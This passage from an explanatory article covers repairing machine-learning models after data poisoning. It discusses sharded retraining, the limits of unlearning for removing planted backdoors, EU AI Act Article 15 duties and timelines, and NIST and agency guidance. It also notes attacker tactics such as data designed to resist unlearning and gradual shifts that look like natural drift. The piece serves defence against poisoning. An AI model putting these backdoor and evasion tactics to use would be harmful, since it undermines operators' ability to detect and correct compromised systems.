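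An operator can also prepare for repair before training starts by dividing the contributors among several models that vote on each decision. Removing one contributor then means retraining only one model. Cao and colleagues point out that this saves little retraining when attackers have contributed to many of the models, and each model learns from less data.

### When unlearning leaves the poison behind

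Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training data from a trained model. Researchers developed it mainly for privacy requests, in which a person asks a company to delete their data and the company knows exactly which data to remove. After an attack, the operator usually knows only part of what the attacker contributed.

Privacy researchers judge every other deletion method against retraining without the deleted data. Schoepf and Foster (2024) note in *Potion* that even retraining fails after poisoning, because the model relearns the error from the examples the operator missed. Going by the 250-document study, an operator facing 500 planted documents would need to find about 400 of them before retraining, because finding only half would leave enough to plant the backdoor again.

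*Potion* offers a way to remove a trigger from a trained model when the operator has found only some of the poisoned data. It improves SSD, an earlier unlearning method, by making it less sensitive to unusual examples. The average loss of accuracy from unlearning fell from 5.68% to 1.41%.

Identifying all the poisoned data doesn't guarantee a successful repair either. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning methods on image classifiers with flipped labels or backdoors, and assumed that the owner had identified every poisoned image. Results varied widely with the type of attack and its setting. One method, PGU, worked with 2,500 mislabelled images from CIFAR-10 but failed to maintain the model's accuracy with 5,000, a tenth of the training set.

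An attacker can also target the repair. Some unlearning methods take longer for some data than for others, and *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that a contributor can design data that is slow to unlearn and then ask for its removal. An operator using such a method should set a time limit and retrain from scratch if unlearning exceeds it.

Because of these failures, the operator should treat a repaired model as a new release and test it in full. The tests should include the wrong decisions that exposed the attack and variations on them, because a repair that fixes only the reported message may leave the rest of the error in place.

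### What official texts require and advise

The EU's AI Act sets the main legal requirements for testing of this kind, in its Article 15. They apply only to high-risk systems, so an ordinary mail filter or phone keyboard would not normally have to meet them. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page includes three duties that bear on retraining:

- Providers must declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and the system must perform consistently throughout its life.
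- Systems that keep learning in use must, as far as possible, avoid feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.
- Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning and model poisoning.

The accuracy declared in a system's instructions is a fixed reference. Ten releases that each lose 0.5 points would leave the system 5 points below it.

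The EU AI Act uses "model poisoning" for tampering with pre-trained components. A false update from a federated learning participant doesn't fit that definition well, but it probably falls under the broader duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs or performance. Article 15 sets no numerical limits and names no aggregation rule or test. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

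None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product law. Systems on the market before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and it isn't obvious whether routine retraining counts as such a change. Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems' design doesn't change.

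NIST's catalogue is advisory. NIST calls targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against, and notes that determined attackers can design updates that get past robust aggregation rules. For targeted attacks, it mostly suggests ordinary security measures, such as controlling who can change the training data and recording where the data came from.

The joint guidance in *AI Data Security* is more practical, and also voluntary. The agencies want operators to clean the data before every training or fine-tuning run and to monitor the model's inputs and outputs. They also suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but this advice needs care. In the 250-document study, extra clean data hardly changed how many poisoned documents an attack needed, and in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues it made the poison work.

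The agencies also advise that slow changes in performance are more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt ones an attack. That may be true of most attacks, since many attackers want quick results. But an attacker who shifts a detector a little at every retraining causes a slow change, which anyone following this advice would mistake for drift.
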